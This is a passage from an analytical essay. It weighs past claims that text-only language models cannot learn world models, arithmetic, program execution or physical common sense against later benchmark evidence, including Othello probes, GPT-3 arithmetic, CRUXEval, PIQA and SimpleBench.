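*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the worry that a probe can be complicated enough to compute the board for itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, and that a probe that only adds up weighted numbers can then read the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.99 for such a probe, well above what is possible when ignoring the flips. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025)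 found that seven language models trained on Othello games also learned the board.

So a system can infer something that its data never mention, which makes the premise false as a general principle. It could still be true of much everyday knowledge. A complete list of moves determines the exact state of the board, but the world's text doesn't determine the state of the world in the same way. Game records also have no reporting bias, since nobody leaves out a move because it was obvious.

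### Maps with impossible streets

A model can also give the right answers without having learned the structure behind them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

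Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used journeys through Manhattan. They trained networks on an origin, a destination and the list of turns between them, and nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal. But the street map they reconstructed from one network's routes had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A network trained on shortest routes found a valid route 99% of the time. That fell to 66% when they forced it to take an unexpected but legal turn at 1% of its steps. They saw something similar in GPT-4. It solved all their seating puzzles when the clues settled who sat where, but when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could come next.

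The bad map is misleading, because the network that produced it had learned Manhattan's streets but used that knowledge unreliably. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined this network, which had been trained on random journeys. They could reliably identify 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections from its internal numbers, and when they edited its position in those numbers, it usually chose a correct turn for the new place. The errors arose because the codes for intersections overlap, so the network sometimes lost track of its position on long and unusual journeys. Strengthening the code for the correct position raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

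The network trained on shortest routes really had learned a poor map, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where the network trained on random games did well in their tests and the one trained on championship games did badly. This is probably the best evidence here for the pessimists, because people write with a purpose, just as they play to win or take the quickest way home, and records made for a purpose leave out much of the world. The random datasets were also much larger, which could account for some of the difference. But a network trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, about a third as many journeys as the random set, reached only 17.1%, so quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

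In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very well. They then gave it a few examples of gravitational forces and asked for the rest. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different sets of solar systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure largely to how the network received its data. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. With continuous coordinates and some noise during training, a similar network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When it was given only the last few positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces. Training a network to predict can therefore lead it to the underlying law, although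 in this case people who already knew the law chose the design.

### What the strongest statements predict

The philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun make the boldest version of the argument in their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*. They accept that predicting text forces a model to acquire some real understanding, including the ability to explain jokes and solve word problems. But they think language carries little information about irregular shapes, moving objects or physical skills. They conclude that no system that learns only from language will reach human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

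That conclusion is hard to check, because they also expect such systems to seem intelligent to anyone who examines them only superficially, and they don't say what would count as a deeper examination. As it stands, the verdict is "untestable". Some of their supporting claims are much more definite. They wrote that a model can explain long division without being able to do it, and that models have the memory of roughly a paragraph and will accept a contradiction if it comes a few minutes later. The memory claim described the models of 2022, and models can now take in whole books at once. LeCun has offered other concrete tests, such as asking what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table.

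In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum gives a different reason for doubting that text is enough. He argues that brains are built from the start to model the world, and that experience and language extend that ability. Mice find their way around and handle objects with brains about a thousand times smaller than a human's and no large body of training data. If Tenenbaum is right, LeCun's calculation measures the wrong thing, because much of a child's advantage exists before the child takes in any data.

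Tenenbaum expects models developed mainly by adding data and computing power to stay "jagged", meaning excellent at some hard tasks and poor at easier ones. His example is GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 got a perfect score on a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students but less than 75% on one for eight- and nine-year-olds. Testing this prediction requires a list of easy tasks fixed in advance, because otherwise critics can always look for another one that a model fails.

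His claim about toy blocks is more precise. Researchers showed people pictures of block towers and asked whether they would fall. According to Tenenbaum, no AI system has matched people's answers as accurately as a program that runs rough physical simulations of each tower. A new model could overturn this, but the test measures agreement with people, including their mistakes, so a model that predicted real collapses better than people do might score worse. The models that did badly in the study he cites had also been trained on images, so a lack of pictures can't explain their failure.

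Tenenbaum also reports that a language model can do much better with a physics simulator. His colleagues had the model translate written descriptions of block scenes into code for a simulation, and the results predicted people's judgements almost as well as the earlier program had from pictures. He takes this as support for keeping language separate from the rest of thinking. For a forecaster, it also means that a gap in what a model learned from text may not last long if engineers can connect the model to a simulator. Tenenbaum expects that within two years, researchers will often take only a day to build simulation-based models of thinking that used to take weeks to program.

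Lupyan and colleagues, by contrast, predict that AI systems that learn without any language will struggle with analogies and with working out what others think, however much video they see. A system trained only on video that did well at both would be strong evidence against that prediction.

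## Arithmetic and running computer programs

Arithmetic is a good first test of these arguments, because Bender and Koller named a specific task that they thought no pure language model could do. But arithmetic covers several abilities. A small sum such as three plus five may need only memory. There are just 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100, and a large model could in principle memorise them all. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, too many to memorise, so a model would need a procedure that works at any length. A word problem also requires choosing the right operations, and proving a new theorem requires finding an argument that nobody has written down.

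### Three plus five

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on a single sum, "Three plus five equals", and described the test in an appendix to their paper. In December 2019 they recorded the model's first five continuations. Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five) and one gave no number. Several then continued with fiction or, in one case, a complaint about the Catholic Church. Bender and Koller expected any pure language model to fail because they regarded arithmetic as something outside language.

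By the time their paper came out in July 2020, a pure language model had already succeeded. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had appeared in May, and GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, with no post-training. The researchers gave it ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random examples of each and some solved examples in the prompt. These are its scores for addition and subtraction:

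| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Up to 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Up to 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Up to 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. A smaller version with 13 billion weights got only about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right. Anyone who tested only the smaller version might have thought Bender and Koller were right.

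GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. For the subtractions, they found two. They searched for only two ways of writing each problem, so they could have missed some, but probably not enough to explain a score of 80%.

The verdict on "any pure LM" is "refuted". The prediction went wrong because the answer to a sum is itself text, so a model can learn the rule from form. Bender and Koller had argued that explicit cues in a prompt can provide a signal that goes beyond form, and a defender of the original claim could say that the solved examples in GPT-3's prompt did this. But a solved sum is only more text, and GPT-3 without any examples did much better than the smaller versions did with them.

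### How a language model adds

When GPT-3 got a sum wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than a failure to recall a memorized answer. Carrying is awkward for a system that writes from left to right, because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the question. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. People using pencil and paper avoid this by starting from the right, but a model that answers immediately has to work out every carry before it writes anything.

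Tokenization makes arithmetic harder for language models. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains that a model's fixed vocabulary splits large numbers in unpredictable places. For example, 12345 might become "123" and "45" while 1234 becomes "12" and "34", so the columns don't line up. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) tested a remedy by training GPT-2 further on arithmetic problems in which it first split each number into digits. GPT-2 then did well on four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 had mostly failed. It still had no experience of quantities outside text, so at least part of the original obstacle was the way numbers appeared in the text.

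*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examined how arithmetic works inside four models that had been trained to predict text but had not been through post-training. One of them, the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, got every sum in the test right. Its vocabulary includes whole tokens for numbers such as "147", so nothing in its input separates the hundreds from the tens and units. Even so, the paper reports separate pathways inside the network for different digit positions, somewhat like the columns children learn to use in written arithmetic.

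*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that a small model, Gemma-2-2b, had not learned one general rule for addition. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) tested multiplication in Qwen2.5 models of various sizes and found that the small ones did clearly better on problems that appear in ordinary text than on others. The larger ones relied less on memory. Their wrong answers were more often off by a multiple of ten, as happens when a person slips during long multiplication, and their accuracy fell more when a problem required carrying.

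Models still carry out these procedures unreliably on long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most made some errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run code. Missed carries and misaligned columns accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's.

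### Does multiplication set a limit?

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made the best later argument for a limit, one unrelated to grounding. It argued that the way language models compute prevents them from reliably combining many steps. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew.

Lack of practice was one possible explanation, so Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed at larger ones. Training it on problems with all the working written out gave the same result. They then continued training long after the scores had stopped improving, at a cost of about $90,000, but GPT-3 still failed at larger problems. Even when it correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size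 it had not practised, its working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. It had apparently recognised the answer, or parts of it, without deriving it from the steps.

They backed this up with a mathematical argument. Suppose a calculation has n steps, each using the result of the one before, and let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after step n. At each step the model slips with probability ε. If the previous result was wrong, the chance of getting back to the right one is at most c. Then

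sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers results that were right and stay right, and the second covers results that were wrong and become right. As n grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, a long calculation ends correctly at most about 1% of the time.

The conclusion depends mainly on the size of c. Dziri and colleagues expected it to be tiny, because a wrong intermediate number normally leads to the right answer only by luck. That is reasonable for a model that never checks its work. But if a model repairs half of its wrong results at the next step, c is 0.5 and the same formula allows an accuracy of 98%. A lower slip rate also raises accuracy. Dziri and colleagues point out that the proof isn't specific to language models, so it would apply equally to a person working by hand who never checked their work.

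They concluded that the problem "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution", though they acknowledged that they lacked the money and access to test this further. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that write long passages of working before they answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared several models at different settings. An answer to a multiplication counted as right if its first 15 significant digits were correct:

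| Model | Little or no working | Full working |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

GPT OSS 120B, a text-only model, scored 87.2% when it wrote out its full working. Scores vary widely between models, so writing out the working is evidently not enough unless the model does it carefully.

Models that don't write out their steps still face something like the limit that Dziri and colleagues described. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models can multiply three-digit numbers in one go more than 90% of the time, but that even the leading models cannot multiply five-digit numbers this way. In experiments described in the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, small networks of two to twelve layers got fewer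 than 1% of four-digit multiplications right after ordinary training. Multiplication requires a network to keep early results and use them for later digits, which these networks never learned to do. A model that writes out its steps can keep those results in the text.

By mid-2026 the best models could multiply quite large numbers. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered seven multiplication problems five times without a mistake. The largest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. People like to write about that product because it is unusual, so a model may have seen the answer. GPT-5's 97.8% is therefore better evidence. But *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* found that accuracy was often close to zero for problems harder than multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros. Models probably differ this much partly because some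 write out far more working than others.

The claim that written steps can't solve the problem is "refuted" by GPT OSS 120B for numbers much longer than those GPT-4 failed on. The broader claim that accuracy keeps falling as numbers get longer is "standing", though it matters little in practice when a model can run a calculator program.

### From word problems to open problems

Progress on word problems was faster. CodeSOTA, a website that collects test scores, lists GPT-3 at 8% on a standard set of primary-school word problems. By 2025, every leading model scored above 95%.

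Competition problems looked much harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. One problem is to find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (seven). The models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students each had an hour to solve twenty of the problems by hand. A student who disliked maths got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

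Hendrycks and colleagues then estimated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%, which is impractical. This figure follows from the GPT-2 results. The largest GPT-2 model had fifteen times as many weights as the smallest and scored 6.9%, compared with 5.4%. That is about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 26 tenfold increases, starting from about 10⁹ weights.

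This was a very long extrapolation from a small range of model sizes. The same paper also showed that extra training on maths exercises let a model with 0.1 billion weights match one 130 times larger, so performance did not depend on size alone. Hendrycks and colleagues said that larger versions of the existing models would not be enough and that progress would need "new algorithmic advancements", but they didn't say that the problems would stay unsolved.

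In 2021, asking a model to write out a solution before its answer lowered its score, but with new methods, models later learned to make good use of their own working. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, a text-only model with 32 billion weights, solved many of the MATH problems on all ten attempts at each. CodeSOTA lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 98.2% on a sample of 500 MATH problems.

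The idea that a language model of practical size would stay bad at competition maths is "refuted". The narrower forecast, about making models bigger and changing nothing else, was never properly tested, because engineers also changed the training. It may have been right. But someone who used the 10³⁵ figure to predict when machines could do this kind of maths would have been wrong by decades or more.

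Contest problems have published solutions, so some of these high scores may come from memory, but open problems have no solution to memorise. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models, which had not been trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a flat arrangement of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this took about 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars. A mathematician who had been doing closely related research questioned whether OpenAI had borrowed the direction of the work.

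A month later, proofs had become much cheaper. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed in *On mass-produced math*. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

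OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed on 18 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that a wave can become extremely concentrated only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much more spread out than in the worst case. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), the model proved the conjecture in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary equation. A day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

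The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved in November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the search and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and no paper explains it. Human experts have had more success understanding an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, which they had already worked through when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared.

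OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models also train on images, so these proofs are weaker evidence about learning from text alone than Qwen3-32B's contest answers are. They still show that a failure to add three and five was a poor guide to what language models would be doing seven years later. However, mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because checkable answers suit reinforcement learning, which may not count as learning from text.

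### The Java test

Bender and Koller proposed a second test, in which it is easier to identify what the model lacks. In it, engineers train a language model on all the correctly written Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The training data includes only the code, with no running programs and no examples of a program's output for a given input. The engineers then show the model a program and ask for its output.

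Bender and Koller treated the meaning of a program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They argued that code on its own doesn't contain information about how to execute it, so a model trained only on code can't learn this meaning. They admitted that the test was "patently unfair" and said that this was their point.

Real code contains some of the missing information, in assertions like those Merrill and colleagues studied. Programmers use assertions in unit tests to check what a function returns for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition now looks unnecessary. When a language model reaches an assertion that a function's result equals some number, it has to predict the number. Working out what the function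 does would help it predict correctly, so ordinary training already rewards this. Comments and manuals also describe what code does.

In *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can work out what programs do. They used a language model to generate many short Python functions and ran them to get the correct outputs. After removing any that needed complicated arithmetic or too much memory, they picked 800 at random. A good programmer should be able to solve each one in about a minute.

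One function removes every "a" from the end of a piece of text, then every "e" from the end of what is left. For the input "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing because the text ends in "e", and the second removes the two "e"s, leaving "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the steps had come in the opposite order. Overall, GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs right, and 81% when it wrote out its working first. The best open-source model got 44% without working.

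Being able to write code didn't guarantee being able to follow it. WizardCoder, a model trained on material derived from OpenAI's models, scored 73.2% on a popular test of writing short programs, compared with 53.7% for the model it was built from. But it did no better than that model on CRUXEval, which tests the ability to follow code. This is a good reason to test program execution directly rather than infer it from the quality of the code a model writes.

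Later models did better, even small ones. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives a score of about 56% both for predicting outputs and for finding an input that produces a given output. In *Every Sample Matters* (2025), another small model, Ling-Coder-Lite, was very slightly better at predicting outputs than a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder. All these scores are more than eighteen months old, so they are only a lower bound for the models of late 2026. The 800 problems have been public since January 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

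None of these models took exactly the test that Bender and Koller described. StarCoder 2, which learned mostly from source code, probably came closest. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that it did better than a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on both CRUXEval tasks. But its training data included ordinary GitHub material, with comments and unit tests, so the result doesn't show what a model could learn without any examples of inputs and their outputs.

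The verdict on Bender and Koller's original Java test is "disputed", because the available evidence comes from models that had more to learn from than the test allowed. The broader claim that a text-only model can't learn to work out what a program will do is "refuted". Qwen2.5-Coder gave the exact output for more than half of a random set of programs, and it learned to do so from the kind of text programmers normally write.

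## Physical common sense

Physical common sense is knowledge of how everyday objects behave, for example that a full cup spills when somebody tips the tray. It is easy to confuse with three other abilities. One is calculating how fast a falling cup hits the floor, which a toddler can't do despite knowing that the cup will fall. The others are judging by eye whether a tower of blocks is about to topple, which also takes vision, and catching the cup, which also takes control of an arm. A model could be good at any one of these four abilities and bad at the rest.

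### The object on the table

In January 2022, LeCun gave Fridman the example of an object on a table. Everybody knows that if you push the table, the object will move too. LeCun said "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this", and concluded that a machine trained on text would never learn it, not even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is". He was claiming that this is impossible in principle, and the claim is unusually easy to test on a language model because he supplied both the question and the right answer.

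The example illustrated LeCun's wider view that text leaves out too much. He thought it was hopeless to write the missing facts down by hand, as the builders of Cyc had tried to do. He put the basic physics of the world first on his list of problems to solve, and joked that whatever separates human intelligence from that of other animals was number 634. A cat copes with this physics using fewer than a billion neurons, and he believed that cats learn nearly all of it by watching.

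LeCun's premise about text is doubtful. People rarely write that things on a table move with the table, but they do write "mind my coffee" when somebody shifts a table, which makes sense only if the coffee will move too. Even Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), who argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only imitate reasoning, accept that a model has probably read something like "the cup fell off the table after being pushed". They suspect that knowledge built from such anecdotes is patchy, so that a model might know about many particular falls without treating gravity as universal. But they say it is often good enough to answer questions about cause and effect, and LeCun's example is such a question.

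OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the interview. Its first version, trained only on text and code, could answer that the object would move with the table. The verdict on LeCun's prediction is "refuted".

One correct answer is weak evidence of a general ability, though. The interview had a large audience, and any transcript posted online would include the explanation of the table example, which could then end up in later models' training data. Testing LeCun's broader claim requires many questions, preferably ones that nobody has discussed in public.

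### The bear and the sticks

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus could not help a woman who had only a few sticks to defend herself against a bear. They gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and its continuations would not have helped her either. As with the arithmetic prompt, this is weak evidence about what GPT-2 had learned, since a web page that contains a cry for help about a bear is more likely to be a story than a survival guide.

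The bear is also a poor test of common sense. Most people have never met one, and they know from reading and hearsay that they should back away slowly, look large and not run. Park authorities publish this advice, so a text-only model can learn it much as a city dweller does. Assistants have been able to give it since ChatGPT, and the prediction that a system trained on form would have nothing useful to offer is "refuted". Explaining how to make a weapon out of sticks is harder because it depends on the sticks, but a person on the other island who couldn't see them would have the same difficulty.

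### Fixing the examples or fixing the problem

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis assembled 157 short tests of common sense for GPT-3, published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests. He ran nearly all of them twice, once with GPT-3 set to always produce its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. GPT-3 failed about half the time.

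Critics published many such failures, and newer models then often got the same questions right, which made some people suspicious. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed one case in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022). The economist Gary Smith had asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and it had answered that there was no need to worry. Gelman's title raises the possibility that people were correcting embarrassing answers by hand. If so, an improved answer would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

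In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander checked whether OpenAI had inserted answers to Marcus's prompts. He gave a later version of GPT-3 simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tried them, word for word. With each one he also asked a similar question of his own, which no one could have patched in advance. He found no sign that OpenAI had inserted the answers.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* Marcus agreed that some of the examples had been remedied but maintained that "the general problems have not", and he included physical reasoning among those problems. He was right that a handful of repaired examples can't establish a general ability, but he had started from a handful of failures, which can't establish a general inability either. Both sides needed a large set of questions chosen in advance.

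### Separating an egg with a water bottle

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues built a set of questions about physical common sense in 2019, called PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering). Each question gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it, one of which won't work. One goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic water bottle. The right method is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and stop squeezing, so that the suction lifts the yolk. The wrong one is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. The two descriptions share most of their words, so a model gets little help from statistics about which words usually appear with eggs.

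People chose correctly about 95% of the time. The best model at launch, RoBERTa, managed about 77% after training on some 16,000 practice questions. That sounds closer to human performance than it was, because a coin toss scores 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1.

On this reckoning people knew about 90% of the answers and RoBERTa about 54%.

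GPT-3 reached 82.8% on PIQA the following year with only a few solved examples in its prompt, or about 66% after correcting for guessing. Its developers marked the result as possibly contaminated. PIQA's question writers had taken ideas from the do-it-yourself site Instructables, and some of the same web pages were in GPT-3's training data. A search for overlapping text flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored about three points lower on the rest.

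A drop like that could mean that GPT-3 had memorised some answers. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less room for memorising, showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the flagged questions were easier. Either way, a text-only model was getting about four in five of the unflagged questions right in 2020, well before LeCun's interview. It also seems odd to treat the overlap purely as cheating, because a model that learns from a do-it-yourself guide how to lift a yolk with a bottle has learned a physical fact from text, which is what LeCun thought impossible. Contamination does make it harder to tell whether the model can handle objects that no guide describes.

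A successor, Global PIQA, avoids some of this because researchers wrote new questions by hand in more than a hundred languages. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was trained on images and video as well as text, scored 93.4% on it.

### Ice cubes in a frying pan

SimpleBench, which the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained introduced in 2024, has trick questions, unlike PIQA, whose questions are about sensible tasks. Each question has six possible answers. In one published example, Beth drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg is frying in it. The question gives the number of cubes for some minutes and an average for the whole period, then asks how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan, although the question looks like a sum.

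A model that gets this wrong may know that ice melts, but it calculates with the numbers in the question without considering what is happening to the ice. SimpleBench therefore measures whether a model uses its physical knowledge without a reminder, which arguably matters more in practice than having the knowledge. In 2024 the online magazine Freethink pointed out that the test avoids coding, tools and calculations that people couldn't do in their heads, which makes the comparison with people fairer than in many benchmarks. The test's makers keep most of the questions private to limit contamination.

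On SimpleBench, a small group of volunteers averaged about 84%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models of autumn 2024, got about 42%. About fourteen months later Gemini 3 Pro got about 76%, closing most of a gap that someone in 2024 could have cited as proof that language models lack a basic grasp of the world. The speed of that change is more informative than the remaining eight points, which are no basis for a forecast because the leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than Gemini 3 Pro.

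### Are the failures fundamental?

In a February 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman classify failures of physical common sense in text as "fundamental", meaning that they usually stem from how models are built and trained and appear across many tasks. Their examples include errors about the size and softness of objects, about what is inside or on top of what, and about what people can do with a given object. They argue that people learn these things effortlessly from experience, while language models have only text.

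The studies behind this part of the survey date from 2021 to 2024, so they can't show that the failures persist in later models, as the word "fundamental" implies. The survey also collects failures by design, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some kinds. They call for permanent test sets that researchers would run on every new generation of models.

The remedies that Song and colleagues list also fit poorly with their explanation. For text-based tasks, they suggest further training on text that describes physical facts, prompting the model to reason step by step, and connecting it to tools such as a physics simulator. If the first two reduce the errors, then at least part of the problem lay in which text the model had read and how it used it. If missing senses were the main cause, models that also take in pictures ought to do much better, but they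 report similar gaps in those models.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, provide more detailed evidence about models with vision. They tested whether a model can adjust when objects stop behaving as usual, as cars do on a snowy road. They generated videos of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders colliding, some under normal physics and some under invented laws. In one altered world, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass and carries on at full speed instead of stopping. The model sees a few example videos from that world, with questions and answers. It then gets the opening frame of a new video and chooses the outcome from four options.

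Thirteen open models, with between 1 and 25 billion weights, did badly without examples, even under normal physics. Each was tested on three kinds of collision, and only 6 of the 39 scores were above 80%. The models could often recite the relevant law, such as the conservation of energy, but then failed to apply it. With three examples, the average score of one model, Qwen2-VL, rose from 49% to 98%, and its score on collisions with a wall rose from 7% to 99%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the 7% suggests that without examples Qwen2-VL was consistently misreading the question or giving the same wrong answer.

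The models may have corrected their mistake for the wrong reason. In the altered worlds, Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated ones but kept the written questions and answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 86.8% of cases, so the models were mostly copying a pattern from the written answers and ignoring the collisions. This is the study's most damaging result because it also undermines the models' successes.

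Sreekumar and Boddeti also tested five commercial models, with two examples each. These are three of them, on four of the seven scenarios:

| What happens in the video | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving object hits an equal one and keeps its speed | 5% | 17% | 71% |
| An object gains vertical speed by hitting a wall | 32% | 34% | 98% |
| Red objects, and only red ones, pass through others | 7% | 16% | 11% |
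| A large, light object bounces off a small, heavy one | 90% | 33% | 87% |

The last scenario breaks no law of physics. It tests whether models assume that bigger objects are heavier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did, even though the question stated which object had more mass. Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that the commercial models fail in all but one of the seven scenarios, but this understates the performance of Gemini 2 Flash, which scored above 90% in three. However, all five models failed on the rule about red objects, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor extra training helped the open models much with rules of that kind.

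All five models were small or cheap versions from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. They also concern something narrower than common sense, because a person could know exactly how real objects behave and still be slow to work out, from two short clips, that red objects now pass through other objects.

### Answering and acting

Some of what a robot needs to know to load a dishwasher is easy to put into words, such as that mugs go upside down. The robot also has to judge distance and grip, and correct those judgements continually as it moves. Song and colleagues list many failures of language models that direct robots. Some models proposed physically impossible actions or repeated the same steps in a loop. Others divided a job into sensible steps but misjudged distances. A model that writes out a whole plan at once also cannot detect when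 a step fails, and giving it the result of each step greatly reduces the errors.

SayCan, a system that Google researchers built in 2022, chooses from a robot's fixed set of short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. A language model estimates how useful each skill would be for a user's request. A second network, trained on robots' attempts, estimates the chance that the skill will succeed in the present situation. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two estimates.

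As an example with invented numbers, suppose somebody has spilled a drink. The language model gives "fetch the mop" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. There is no mop in the room, so the second network gives the mop a 0.02 chance of success and the sponge 0.9. The products are 0.01 and 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge. On 101 real tasks, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed it 74% of the time. The language model had learned from text that sponges are for spills, but it played no part in moving the arm.

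For RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind took a model that had already learned from text and pictures on the web and trained it to produce robot movements as tokens. In situations absent from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. But the developers found that the web training added no new motions. RT-2 could apply a grasp to an unfamiliar object, but it had learned the grasp itself from the robot data.

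More robot data extends those skills. In September 2025 the company Figure showed its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, and said this required new training data but no new algorithm. A claim that text alone can't teach a machine to load a dishwasher therefore gets the verdict "overtaken". It may well be right about text, but machines with other training can now do the job, at least in a company's demonstration.

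LeCun's table example was about knowing what will happen, which a model can show in a sentence. Failing at housework therefore doesn't support his claim about the table, though people sometimes treat it as support. Someone who has lost the use of their hands can still explain how to stack plates so that they don't chip, and a robot could learn to push a table smoothly without being able to say what will happen to the vase on top. LeCun's wider interest was always in machines that can act, and his cat is a better example of that.

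## Colour, smell and other sensory knowledge

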